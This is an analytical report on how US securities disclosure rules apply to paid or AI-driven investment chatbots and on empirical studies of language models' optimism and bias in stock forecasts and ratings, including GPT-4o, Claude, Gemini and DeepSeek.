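Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to anyone who publishes or circulates a communication describing a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer. They must disclose the payment and its amount, even if the communication is accurate. In October 2022 Kim Kardashian settled SEC charges under this section over an Instagram post about a crypto token. The post included the tag "#ad" and a statement that it was not financial advice, but it did not disclose the $250,000 payment.

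Suppose a listed battery maker pays the deployer of an investing chatbot $300,000 a year to mention it when users ask about energy stocks. Each of those answers describes a security for payment, so Section 17(b) of the Securities Act requires the deployer to disclose the $300,000. A "sponsored" label is not enough because it omits the amount. The deployer should not rely on the system prompt to make the model add the disclosure, because the model may sometimes leave it out. Ordinary software could attach it to every answer that names the company. Section 17(b) covers letters, so it probably also covers a reply to a single user, whereas Regulation AC and Rule 2241 leave out analysis sent to fewer than 15 people.

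The result depends on what the company pays for. If it pays only for its batteries to appear in answers about home energy storage, the chatbot is describing a product, and Section 17(b) does not apply. A broad marketing contract is harder to judge if it leads the chatbot to speak well of the company whenever its name comes up, including when someone asks about its shares. The SEC would have to show that the payment was at least partly for describing the shares, and the contract might never mention them.

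Section 17(b) also misses several incentives that could bias a chatbot:

- **Trading income.** A broker might pay the deployer $2 for every trade a user makes through a link in the chat. The Securities Act counts brokers as dealers, so the payer could be covered. But the broker is paying for trades in any stock, not for a description of one, so the deployer probably has nothing to disclose. It still has a broker's reason to prefer buy recommendations.
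- **The deployer's own shares.** Nobody pays the deployer to praise a company it partly owns.
- **Payments from other investors.** A hedge fund that owns the stock may be neither its issuer, an underwriter nor a dealer. The section does cover indirect payments, so it would apply if the fund were passing on the company's money.

The fraud rules only partly fill these gaps, because silence about a conflict is generally not fraud unless it makes another statement misleading or the law requires disclosure. A deployer that advertises "unbiased" stock picks while earning $2 a trade takes a greater legal risk than one that makes no such claim. If the deployer were an investment adviser, it would have a fiduciary duty to disclose the trading income and the shareholding whether or not it claimed to be unbiased.

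### Sellers of AI ratings and research that companies pay for

Independent research vendors have a better claim to the publisher's exclusion than chatbots do. Under Judge Marrero's reasoning, a vendor that uses a language model to rate 5,000 stocks each morning and sells the full list to every subscriber is a publisher, provided it is disinterested and its statements are honest. It does not need an analyst to certify the ratings, and it does not have to disclose the percentages of buys, holds and sells that Rule 2241 requires brokers to publish. Subscribers would therefore find it harder to notice an overly optimistic model.

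The vendor would weaken its claim to the exclusion if it added a chat window that told each subscriber what to do with their own portfolio. It would probably lose the exclusion for any service that traded automatically on its ratings. After the Seeking Alpha decision, Mondaq (2024) published a warning that operators of auto-trading platforms and providers of model portfolios should still be careful to stay within the exclusion. A vendor may keep the exclusion despite a conflict of interest that matters to subscribers. The Supreme Court worried about publishers promoting securities in which they have an interest, and a vendor that earns referral fees from a broker may have no interest in any particular stock.

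Some research firms charge the companies they write about. Section 17(b) allows this if each report states who paid and how much. Some writers and companies have repeatedly hidden these payments. In April 2017 the SEC announced cases against 27 people and companies over promotional articles that readers could mistake for independent analysis. More than 250 of the articles falsely stated that the companies they discussed had not paid the writer. Language models make it cheaper to produce such articles and to vary them so that they appear to come from different authors.

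Disclosure of the fee, like the EU's label for issuer-sponsored research, reveals little about how the research company produced the opinion. The EU at least backs its label with a code of conduct, whereas Section 17(b) requires only disclosure. Paid research may also fail the Supreme Court's test of disinterested commentary, in which case the seller could be an unregistered investment adviser even if it discloses every fee.

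### What officials have said in 2025 and 2026

No SEC rule, state regulator or court appears to have decided during these two years whether a general chatbot is an investment adviser. The closest official statements came from Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management. According to Regulatory and Compliance's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation Forward Agenda* (2025), Daly wanted the industry's help with questions including whether an AI agent's output is marketing or investment advice, and when an AI system must register.

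Daly returned to the subject in February 2026 with the example of a fund that offers investors an AI agent trained on its official documents. Tunstall (2026), in *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue*, reports that Daly asked whether such an agent would require registration as an adviser, called the legal questions "solvable" and previewed no new rules. By October, Daly had told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That advice helps firms that know they are advisers, but not a chatbot company that doubts it is one.

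SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules and said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*).

This principle is harder to apply when customers bring their own AI agent to a broker. In a June 2026 letter to Atkins, House Democrats Foster and Sherman (2026) and several colleagues described brokers that let customers connect outside agents to their trading accounts. The brokers state in disclaimers that they do not supervise or audit the agents. Each broker can therefore argue that the agent is not its tool, while the AI company can argue that it is not a securities firm.

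The letter asked when an AI agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether providers of such agents must disclose conflicts and act in users' best interest. It requested answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by August 13, and none appears to have followed.

State regulators have focused on fraud and on firms that are already registered. A September notice from NASAA (2026), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, warns investors about scams that use AI. A NASAA project group has also written guidance for registered advisers who use AI.

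A court could settle the question before a regulator does. The Seeking Alpha subscribers could sue for their fees without the SEC acting first, and a ChatGPT subscriber who followed a personalized recommendation could bring the same kind of claim. Users of a free chatbot would have less reason to sue because they would have no fees to recover.

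## How optimistic language models are about stocks

Researchers have used two methods to test whether language models learned in training to be optimistic about stocks. Some ask a model to forecast returns and compare the forecasts with the stocks' actual returns. Others count how many stocks a model rates a buy. The methods can give different results, since a model that makes modest forecasts could still rate nearly every stock a buy.

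### Forecasts of monthly returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, picked 50 random months between 1926 and 2023 and ten companies of different sizes for each month. For each of the 500 cases, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, up to ten years of the stock's monthly returns, without the company's name or the dates. They asked it to forecast the next month's return, and to give a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

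GPT-4o forecast an average stock return of 2.0% a month. The past returns in its prompts averaged 1.38%, and the stocks went on to return 1.12%. Compounded over a year, the forecast comes to about 27% and the actual return to about 14%.

The forecasts differ from the past average by a statistically significant amount. The gap between the forecasts and the actual returns is less certain in this sample, because one month's return on one stock is mostly noise. An unbiased model would produce a gap that large by chance about one time in nine. An earlier run with 10,000 prompts did find a highly significant difference.

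Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative. That is partly reasonable, since investors would not normally hold a stock they expected to lose money. But GPT-4o's middle and high forecasts were also above the past averages, so its optimism was not limited to avoiding negative forecasts. The optimism was strongest for stocks with poor past returns. When the researchers instead asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the forecasts averaged 4.11% a month, or about 62% a year.

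GPT-4o's ranges for stock returns were too narrow. A range with a 1-in-10 chance of a miss on each side should contain 80% of outcomes, but GPT-4o's ranges contained 69%. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns would have captured 78%. Most of the misses were on the high side, with 19% of returns above the range and 11% below it. GPT-4o forecast too high a return on average but underestimated how often a single stock makes a very large gain. Finance chiefs did much worse in an older survey that Chen and colleagues cite, where their 80% ranges contained the market's actual return only 36% of the time.

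The format of the data also affected the forecasts. They were again above the past average when the researchers presented twelve months of returns as a bar chart, but significantly below it when they presented the same months as a line chart of the share price. The difference was 1.76 percentage points a month. A broker could therefore make its AI analyst's forecasts more or less optimistic by changing the chart in the prompt, without mentioning optimism.

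### Recent winners and the limits of prompting

Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4o extrapolates recent trends. They had it rank the stocks from 1,283 past contests on Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do over the next week. They gave GPT-4o only the stocks' returns for the previous twelve weeks. The latest week's return counted more than ten times as much as the week before's in GPT-4o's rankings, compared with about three times as much in the human players' rankings. Stock returns tend to reverse slightly from one week to the next, so the stocks that GPT-4o ranked highest because of their recent gains tended to do worse.

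The comparison with people is imperfect because the human players could also read the news. But GPT-4o relied about as heavily on recent returns when the researchers added figures on each company's size, profits and valuation, and when they relabeled the returns as changes in cash flow.

Extrapolation differs from optimism because it makes forecasts too pessimistic after a bad month. In a rising market both errors make forecasts too high, and a model with both would make its most optimistic forecasts for the stocks that had already risen most.

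In another test, researchers gave GPT-4o twelve months of S&P 500 returns and asked it to predict whether the market would rise or fall over the next six months. They repeated this for 438 months from 1987 to 2024. The share of bullish answers exceeded the share of bearish ones by 37 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points among individual investors surveyed over the same period. The market rises in most six-month periods, so GPT-4o's answers are not necessarily wrong, but they show how readily it predicts a rise from past returns alone.

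Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview gave answers to the market question that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.67 to 0.74. The researchers tested these models only for extrapolation, so the 2.0% forecast is evidence about GPT-4o alone, which newer models have since replaced.

Prompting did little to reduce GPT-4o's optimism about stocks. The researchers told it to think step by step, to apply a suitable statistical model, or to avoid human biases. A fourth prompt, which summarized research on how investors extrapolate, worked best and reduced the weight GPT-4o put on the latest month's market return by about a third. But with every prompt, its stock forecasts stayed 0.56 to 0.87 points a month above the past average, compared with about 0.6 points originally. GPT-4o could define extrapolation bias correctly when asked, so the problem was not missing information. Writing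 "be objective" in a broker's system prompt is unlikely to correct the model's forecasts.

### Retraining a model to stop chasing winners

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) retrained a model instead of instructing it. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download and modify. Each training example gave twelve months of a stock's returns, without names or dates, and the return that followed. The examples came from 2001 to 2011, and the test covered S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024. The training cost only a few hundred dollars because the method leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, usually less than 1% of the model's size.

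| | Effect on the next month of a 10-point higher return last month | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's forecasts | +3.9 points | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuned model's forecasts | −1.2 points | 2.9% |
| Actual returns | −0.5 points | 1.1% |

Prompting again changed the forecasts less than fine-tuning did. Telling the original model that it was a sophisticated rational investor increased the effect of last month's return on its forecasts from 3.9 to 4.3 points, while a paragraph warning it about extrapolation reduced the effect to 2.3 points. Fine-tuning reversed the effect, perhaps by too much compared with actual returns, although the estimate for actual returns is imprecise. The fine-tuned model also better predicted which stocks would do relatively well.

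In the last column, the original model's average forecast matches the actual average, but the fine-tuned model's is more than twice as high and compounds to about 41% a year. A broker that fine-tuned its model to stop chasing recent winners, and tested it only for that, could therefore publish higher forecasts overall. The original model's accurate average also shows that the optimism in GPT-4o's forecasts is not found in every model, though the two studies used different stocks and periods.

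### Nine months of live ratings

Investors usually ask whether to buy a particular company, which is very different from judging anonymous columns of returns. For *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Zhang's system asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for daily buy, sell or hold calls on 24 large US-listed stocks, most of them technology companies, from February 17 to November 24, 2026. The study counted only the buys and sells.

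The table compares the models with Zhang's own calls on the same stocks and with the analyst ratings that Butters counted in September 2026, again excluding holds.

| Source | Buys and sells | Share that were sells |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,109 | 1.8% |
| Gemini | 685 | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek | 746 | 27.5% |
| Zhang's own calls | 833 | 0.4% |
| Analysts, S&P 500 stocks | about 8,300 | 7.6% |

Claude rated stocks a sell even less often than Wall Street analysts, Gemini about as often, and DeepSeek far more often. The comparison is rough because analysts' ratings usually apply to about the next year and cover many more industries, but it is still evidence against any general claim that language models are more bullish than analysts.

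The three models almost never contradicted each other. Zhang examined the 189 occasions when each rated the same stock a buy or a sell on the same day. All three rated the stock a buy in 97.0% of cases when the market was calm, and in 95.6% of cases when the Nasdaq-100 index had fallen over roughly the previous month.

These figures overstate how much the models agree. Among the stock-days for which Zhang could measure the later return, all three models gave a buy or a sell on only about 5%. DeepSeek gave about 135 sells in the full set, but both of the other models also gave a buy or a sell in at most six of those cases. The disagreement was therefore mostly between one model recommending a sale and at least one other giving a hold or no call. An investor who reads a hold as a mild warning would see much less agreement than 97%.

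The stock list probably contributed too. Zhang chose the companies, added more during the year, and rated them a buy 830 times out of 833. The models may have given so many buys because the list contained successful companies that a technology investor already liked. Running the same prompts on randomly chosen companies, including struggling ones, would have tested this.

The study is also limited because it has one author and covers one country's market over nine months, with a single sell-off. Two of the tested models helped produce the paper. Zhang used Claude to write analysis code and draft text, and DeepSeek as an automated reviewer. Zhang disclosed this, and the results are not favorable to Claude.

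### Three models, about one opinion

A buy rating may deserve little more trust when three chatbots from three companies agree on it, because the models tend to be right and wrong on the same calls. Zhang counted a call as correct if the stock moved in the predicted direction over about a month. By that measure, the correlation between two models' correctness averaged 0.96 across the three pairs.

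The correlation can be converted into a number of independent opinions. If three votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3. The average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three votes count as three independent votes if they are uncorrelated, and as 1.5 if their correlation is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.96, they count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 3 / 2.92, or about 1.03, so the second and third models add almost nothing.

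A majority vote of the three models was no more accurate than the models were on average. On days when each model recommended either buying or selling and the outcome was known, the models were right about 60.1% of the time on average, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time (3p² − 2p³ with p = 0.601).

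The evidence of optimism is that 55 of the 155 unanimous buys with a known return and market condition were wrong, yet the models almost never agreed on a sell. The high correlation alone does not show bias. Models that give the same rating are right or wrong together, so near-unanimous ratings make the correlation high almost automatically, and three excellent analysts would also agree often.

The unanimous buy ratings beat the average. In calm markets, 61.9% of them were right, while 53.2% of all stock-days in the sample were followed by a rise. After a fall, the figures were 69.0% and 61.9%. Part of this advantage may come from riskier stocks rising more in a rising market, which Zhang did not adjust for in this comparison. Zhang also proved that as a shared tendency to recommend buying gets stronger, the accuracy of unanimous buy ratings approaches the share of stocks that rise anyway.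 In the extreme case, a buy rating gives the investor no information about the particular company.

IOSCO warned about dependence on a few suppliers, with many firms licensing the same model. Zhang's result suggests that choosing models from different developers may not solve the problem.

### Older evidence that machines are less optimistic

Some earlier comparisons found that machines were less optimistic than people. Before language models, research firms sold ratings from largely automated programs. *Human Versus Machine* (Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli, 2022) compared these "robo-analysts" with human analysts and found that the programs spread their ratings more evenly across buy, hold and sell. The programs weren't trained on the huge amount of text that language models learn from, so they are a poor guide to how language models behave, but they do show that automating research doesn't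 necessarily produce too many buy ratings.

In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to forecast seven financial measures, including profit growth and the price-earnings ratio, for the companies in China's CSI 300 index. They compared its forecasts with those in analysts' reports from September 2021. The analysts overestimated all seven measures for the end of both 2021 and 2022. ChatGPT's forecasts for 2021 were about right on five measures and slightly low on two. Its forecasts for 2022 were too high on five measures, but by less than the analysts'.

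The 2022 result is more informative because a model could do well over three months by staying close to the latest known figures. Forecasts more than a year ahead leave more room for optimism, and ChatGPT became too optimistic there as well. The study tested financial forecasts, not ratings, so it does not show how many of the 300 companies ChatGPT would have recommended buying.

Papasotiriou, Reynolds and colleagues compared GPT-4's stock ratings with analysts' ratings, but their scoring does not measure optimism directly. It divides the index into fifths, so only 40% of stocks can earn one of the two buy ratings. With the mix of ratings that Butters counted, an analyst with perfect foresight could be right about at most 65% of stocks. Spreading ratings evenly raises that limit but doesn't guarantee a better score, so a model could beat the analysts and still give too many buys. GPT-4's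 ratings often improved when the researchers left out all news, which they attributed to less bias. That fits the idea that some of a model's bias comes from the text it reads.

### Look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias can make a model seem better than it is. Suppose a researcher in 2026 asks a model to rate a company as of January 2023, and the company's shares tripled during 2023. If the model's training text included news of the rise, a buy rating may reflect memory instead of judgment. Telling the model to ignore later events may not help, because it has already learned about them. The bias would also hide optimism, since forecasts that draw on remembered outcomes will be close to those outcomes. This is a particular concern in studies that find models more accurate or more balanced than human analysts.

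The older comparisons hold up reasonably well on this point. Firms published the robo-analysts' recommendations before anyone knew the outcome. The CSI 300 experiment and the study by Papasotiriou and colleagues both used models with training data ending in September 2021 and judged them on later results. The greater weakness of these two studies is their age, because this kind of test needs results from after the training data ends, and newer models have usually appeared by then.

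Chen et al. and Gao et al. hid companies' names and dates. Chen et al. also found that GPT-4o did not extrapolate less in contests set after its training data ended. The weight on the latest return was 23.3 in 2023 and 25.6 in 2024. However, hiding names tests only how a model reads a column of numbers, while a real customer asks about a famous company that the model may have learned to favor.

Recording answers before the outcomes exist is the safest approach. Zhang did this, as did Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk with their monthly scores for Spanish shares. Claude's connection failed during the last two days of Zhang's record, so its calls for those days were made afterwards, but they were too recent to score. Live recording is slow, and nine or ten months cover only a few market conditions, so a model's calls may look sound in a rising year and reckless in the next.

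### General optimism and buy ratings

A model's optimism about stocks could simply reflect optimism about everything. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested 16 models from eight developers for this general leaning. They wrote 60 short scenarios unrelated to the stock market, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing store considering online sales. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure, which should add up to 100%.

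The benchmark's score is a model's success estimate minus the success estimate implied by its failure estimate, or success − (100 − failure). Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism. Fourteen models scored above zero, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) scored below zero, but Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

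This order is the reverse of the one in Zhang's record. Claude gave the fewest sells, although its larger models were the only ones that scored as pessimistic on the benchmark, and DeepSeek gave the most, although its model scored +10.3.

Part of the explanation is that the score is a poor measure of optimism. It measures whether a model assigns too high a probability to whichever outcome the question names. The score equals the success estimate plus the failure estimate minus 100, so swapping the two estimates leaves it unchanged. A model that gives success 70% and failure 45% scores +15, as does a model that gives the reverse. An optimistic model whose estimates sum to 100%, such as 90% for success and 10% for failure, scores zero. Cho and Koshiyama nearly make this point when they note that GPT-5.4-mini overestimated both outcomes.

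A smaller run on six models gives separate averages for success and failure, which allow a better comparison. The true probabilities are unknown, so the difference between the two averages shows only how the models compare with each other.

| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Success minus failure | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +2.6 | +5.0 |
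| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +1.5 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | −1.3 | +9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −5.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | −6.6 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | −7.5 | +3.8 |

On this comparison, both Claude models are still pessimistic, but so is Gemini Pro 3.1, which the benchmark's own score rates as optimistic. Some models still lean optimistic and others pessimistic, but the difference between Anthropic's models and those of other developers is much less clear.

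Some of a model's leaning may come from choices its developer makes after the model has learned from its initial text, and not only from that text. Cho and Koshiyama compared raw models with versions their developers had trained further to act as assistants. This training lowered the score in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four from Meta's Llama family. The score of the largest Llama model they compared rose from −3.1 to +12.2.

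Even if general optimism could be measured perfectly, a model that scored as pessimistic could rate almost every stock a buy, because a rating reduces a probability to one of a few words. For example, a model might put the chance that a large company's shares will rise next month at 60% without a pessimistic leaning and at 54% with one. In both cases a rise is more likely than a fall, so the model rates the stock a buy. If it does the same for all 24 stocks on a list, its ratings will not reveal the pessimism. Leaving out holds, as Zhang did, would also hide any doubts that led a model to avoid choosing between buy and sell.

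Recommending an action is also a different task from estimating a probability. In a small pilot with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly each would recommend acting and, separately, not acting. GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 on probabilities but −37.4 on recommendations. Six of the seven models had negative recommendation scores, meaning they endorsed neither course strongly. The pilot did not include Claude, so it cannot explain Claude's buys, but it shows that a model's score on one type of question is a poor guide to its answers on another.

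The share of stocks a model rates a buy may depend heavily on how the deployer defines the term. If the system prompt defines a buy as a stock that will probably rise, even a pessimistic model can rate most stocks a buy in an ordinary market. If it defines a buy as a stock that will do better than the typical company in its sector, only about half of all stocks can qualify, so a model that rates 97% of them a buy must be wrong about many.

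## ChatGPT and DeepSeek compared on Chinese companies

A model may also be too favorable about a company because its training text lacked the bad news. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, tested for this by asking ChatGPT, an American model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, about the same Chinese companies. ChatGPT forecast higher stock prices and profits and made larger errors. Adding Chinese news to the prompt removed the difference.

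### How the comparison worked

The study covered 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The researchers gave each company's name and ticker symbol to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that they call ChatGPT, and to R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their prompt told the models to act as a professional financial analyst without using current online data. It included no share prices or accounts, so the models had to rely on their training.

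Each model forecast the share price on December 31, 2024, about six months ahead, and earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) for the same date. It also wrote a business description of 150 to 200 words, and the researchers scored its tone with a standard dictionary of positive and negative financial words. When they repeated the questions a week later, the new answers had a correlation above 0.95 with the originals.

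The developers say GPT-4.1's training data ended on June 30, 2024 and R1's a month later. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recorded forecasts for Spanish shares before the outcome, but nobody could do that here because both models came out in 2025, after the target date. The test therefore depends on the developers' dates being right.

### Higher forecasts and larger errors

ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.415 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, or 12.5% of the average actual price of 19.28 yuan. Its forecasts of earnings per share were 0.399 yuan higher, or 68% of the actual average. Its business descriptions were also more positive, by about 0.4 standard deviations.

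ChatGPT's average price error was 12.3% larger than DeepSeek's, and its earnings error was 67.8% larger, so its higher forecasts did not come from better information. Its forecasts were too high even though Shanghai's main index rose 12.9% in the second half of 2024, according to conference slides by Wang, Cao and Yi (2026).

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of each model's own bias. Price forecasts averaged 20.76 yuan across the two models, which implies averages of about 22.0 yuan for ChatGPT and 19.6 yuan for DeepSeek. ChatGPT's forecasts were therefore about 14% too high on average, while DeepSeek's were close to the actual figure. Both models overestimated earnings per share, forecasting averages of about 1.17 yuan (ChatGPT) and 0.77 yuan (DeepSeek) against an actual average of about 0.59 yuan. Because DeepSeek's earnings forecasts were also too high, the 0.399 yuan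 difference between the models understates how much ChatGPT overestimated earnings.

The 67.8% figure is hard to interpret because it implies that DeepSeek's average earnings error was about 2.7 yuan a share, although four-fifths of all the forecasts lay between 0.15 and 1.85 yuan. Extreme cases or a different unit of measurement might explain this.

Both models forecast prices poorly. DeepSeek's forecasts were right on average but inaccurate for individual companies. Bohui Zhang (2026), a professor who discussed the study at the same conference in Singapore, calculated that DeepSeek's average error was 8.83 yuan, or more than 42% of the average forecast.

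A high forecast also doesn't necessarily mean a favorable opinion, because the prompt omitted the current price. If a share has fallen from 15 yuan to 10 and most of a model's training text predates the fall, the model might forecast 14 yuan simply because it learned the old price. The more positive descriptions suggest that outdated prices are not the whole explanation.

### Missing news as the cause

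The researchers suspected that ChatGPT had learned too little from Chinese news. They counted articles about each company in databases of Chinese and US media from June 2022 to June 2024. The average company had 26.9 articles in Chinese media and 1.7 in US media. The averages for negative articles were 14.6 and 0.8.

One example in Wang and colleagues' slides is Hubei Wuchangyu, which received a letter from China's securities regulator about improperly recorded revenue and misleading disclosure in its annual report. A search on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, found many negative articles, while a Google News search found one generic article that did not mention the letter.

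To measure the gap in negative coverage, the researchers used this formula:

gap = (Chinese articles − US articles) / (Chinese articles + US articles)

A company with nine negative articles in Chinese media and one in US media scores 0.8. ChatGPT's price forecasts were about 0.3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's for companies that scored zero, and about 3 yuan higher for companies whose negative news was entirely in Chinese media.

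The same calculation for positive news gave the opposite pattern. ChatGPT's price forecasts were about 4.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's at a score of zero, but about 0.7 yuan lower for companies whose positive news appeared only in Chinese media. Missing positive news can therefore make a model too pessimistic, just as missing negative news can make it too optimistic. The evidence for pessimism is limited to prices. ChatGPT's earnings-per-share forecasts remained higher than DeepSeek's, although the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.30 yuan, and the results for tone were too weak to distinguish from chance.

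Companies also listed in the United States publish more in English and get more US media coverage. For them, ChatGPT's lead was about 30% smaller on price and 55% smaller on earnings. Few mainland companies have a US listing, so this test is weaker evidence than the others.

In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues added summaries of all the Chinese news articles about each company to both models' prompts. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan and its earnings forecasts by about 0.38 yuan, while DeepSeek's forecasts hardly changed. The remaining differences between the two models' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cao and colleagues conclude that the news was missing from ChatGPT's training data. They argue that if ChatGPT had learned the news but given it too little weight, the summaries would have closed only part of the gap.

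That last step is weaker than the rest. Text in a model's prompt may override whatever the model faintly learned in training, in which case the gap would close either way. The result does show that ChatGPT could not use the information until someone supplied it. The paper's two estimates for tone also conflict. One shows no difference between the models once they have the news, while the other implies that ChatGPT became much more negative than DeepSeek.

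The researchers then asked both models about 5,844 US companies and found no significant differences between their answers. This suggests that the gap on Chinese companies doesn't come from a general tendency in DeepSeek to give negative assessments, which should have lowered its assessments of US companies too. Such a tendency was plausible because DeepSeek gave far more sell ratings than Claude or Gemini in the nine-month record of live ratings on US-listed stocks. Cao and colleagues attribute the similar results on US companies to both models having plenty of English-language information. They add that DeepSeek may have learned from ChatGPT's answers, as press reports have alleged.

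AI models given the same English news can differ in how well they use it. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and Deepseek*, had ChatGPT and DeepSeek sort *Wall Street Journal* headlines from 1996 to 2022 into good and bad news. The share of headlines that ChatGPT classified as good news helped predict the US stock market, but the share that DeepSeek classified as good news did not. The researchers attributed this to DeepSeek's less extensive training in English.

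Finally, the researchers asked about 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. If ChatGPT's training had made it speak well of anything Chinese, the gap should have appeared here too. It did not, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out gaps as large as those for real companies.

The table shows ChatGPT's average forecast minus DeepSeek's in each test, including four in which the researchers changed how they asked.

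| Test | Share price | Earnings per share | Tone score | Significant gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | +2.42 yuan | +0.40 yuan | +0.11 | Yes |
| Prompt in Mandarin | +1.52 yuan | +0.25 yuan | +0.08 | Yes |
| Online search allowed | +0.53 yuan | +0.10 yuan | +0.06 | Yes |
| ChatGPT-5 nano instead of GPT-4.1 | +1.66 yuan | +0.18 yuan | +0.05 | Yes |
| Forecast 12 months ahead | +1.85 yuan | +0.32 yuan | Not tested | Yes |
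| Chinese news in the prompt | −0.80 yuan | +0.02 yuan | +0.01 | No |
| US companies | −$0.15 | −$0.10 | +0.03 | No |
| Invented Chinese companies | −0.23 yuan | +0.08 yuan | 0.00 | No |

Online search reduced the price gap by 78%, which fits the explanation that ChatGPT lacked information. But the researchers ran this test after the target date. Unless they restricted the search, a model could have found the actual year-end price, which may account for some of the improvement.

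### The discussant's objections

Bohui Zhang found the evidence convincing overall but proposed another explanation, that ChatGPT has had less contact with Chinese users than DeepSeek. Developers can use conversations to improve their models, so having fewer Chinese users might leave ChatGPT badly calibrated on Chinese companies. This is possible, but it does not readily explain why the gap varied with each company's news coverage or why news summaries closed it.

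Zhang also asked whether the models' forecasts for real companies rely on information, since they can give forecasts for invented companies without any. The two results are compatible if both models fall back on similar default answers when they have no information. For a little-known real company, ChatGPT would stay near its default, while DeepSeek would move away from it because of the Chinese news it was trained on. There is still a danger for brokers, because both models will produce a target price for a company that does not exist.

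A more serious limitation is that the study covers one forecast date and one developer from each country. GPT-4.1 and R1 differ in more than their country of origin, and testing a newer ChatGPT against the same R1 does not remove those other differences. If the cause is the news environment, other American models should also be more optimistic than other Chinese models about companies whose bad news appears only in Chinese. Chinese models would not always be better informed, however. Zhang suggested looking at Chinese companies under US sanctions, where ChatGPT might have the advantage.

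### Did the optimism reach human analysts?

Analysts who use ChatGPT could carry its errors into their own forecasts. Cao and colleagues compared how analysts at US and Chinese brokerages forecast Chinese companies' earnings before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They measured each forecast's optimism as forecast minus actual earnings per share, divided by the share price.

Optimism fell in both groups after the release, by about 1.3% of the share price among analysts in China and 0.9% among those in the United States, so the US analysts became more optimistic only relative to the Chinese ones. The difference, 0.4% of the share price, is 0.08 yuan on a 20-yuan share. It was larger where negative news was mainly in Chinese media and smaller where positive news was mainly there. ChatGPT's own forecasts showed the same pattern.

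The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because they could not see which analysts used AI. Another possible explanation is that China lifted most of its Covid restrictions within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and foreign analysts may have judged the reopening differently from local ones. As a check, the researchers looked at forecasts for US companies and found no significant shift. But the standard error there was about three times the size of the effect on Chinese companies, so the check could easily have missed an effect of the same size.

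Research on analysts' use of AI is mixed on whether to expect a spillover. *AI-powered Analysts* reports that analysts at brokerages with more AI forecast earnings more accurately, partly because AI reduced their optimism bias. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, cite a survey in which 58% of analysts were reluctant to use generative AI in their research, which makes a broad early effect less likely.

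Xue and colleagues' own results show why human review may not catch missing news. After the data company FactSet added an AI tool to its platform in December 2023, US analysts' reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources. Their forecasts also became less accurate relative to other analysts', mainly under heavy workloads. An analyst who covers 20 companies may not have time to read the Chinese news that a model left out.

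### Finding a bias that nobody profits from

OpenAI had no evident stake in Chinese share prices, and the researchers had no reason to want high forecasts. If a broker published ChatGPT's forecasts and disclosed its own interests, readers would not learn from the disclosure that the model had been exposed to almost no bad news about the company.

A statement about sources could disclose, for example, that the model read the company's filings and 40 English-language articles but nothing in Chinese. A broker could meet the European duty to identify important sources without describing what its model learned in training. The developer has that information, and brokers usually cannot inspect it.

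Brokers can test a model's output without the developer's help. For example, a broker could ask its model to rate 200 Chinese companies twice, once with local news in the prompt and once without. If 30 ratings fell from buy to hold with the news included, the broker would know that its standard prompt omitted something important. Cutting every target price by 12% would not fix the problem, because it would make the forecasts worse for companies whose good news was missing. Brokers would have to design such tests themselves. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) found no standard framework for assessing all the biases in financial uses of language models.

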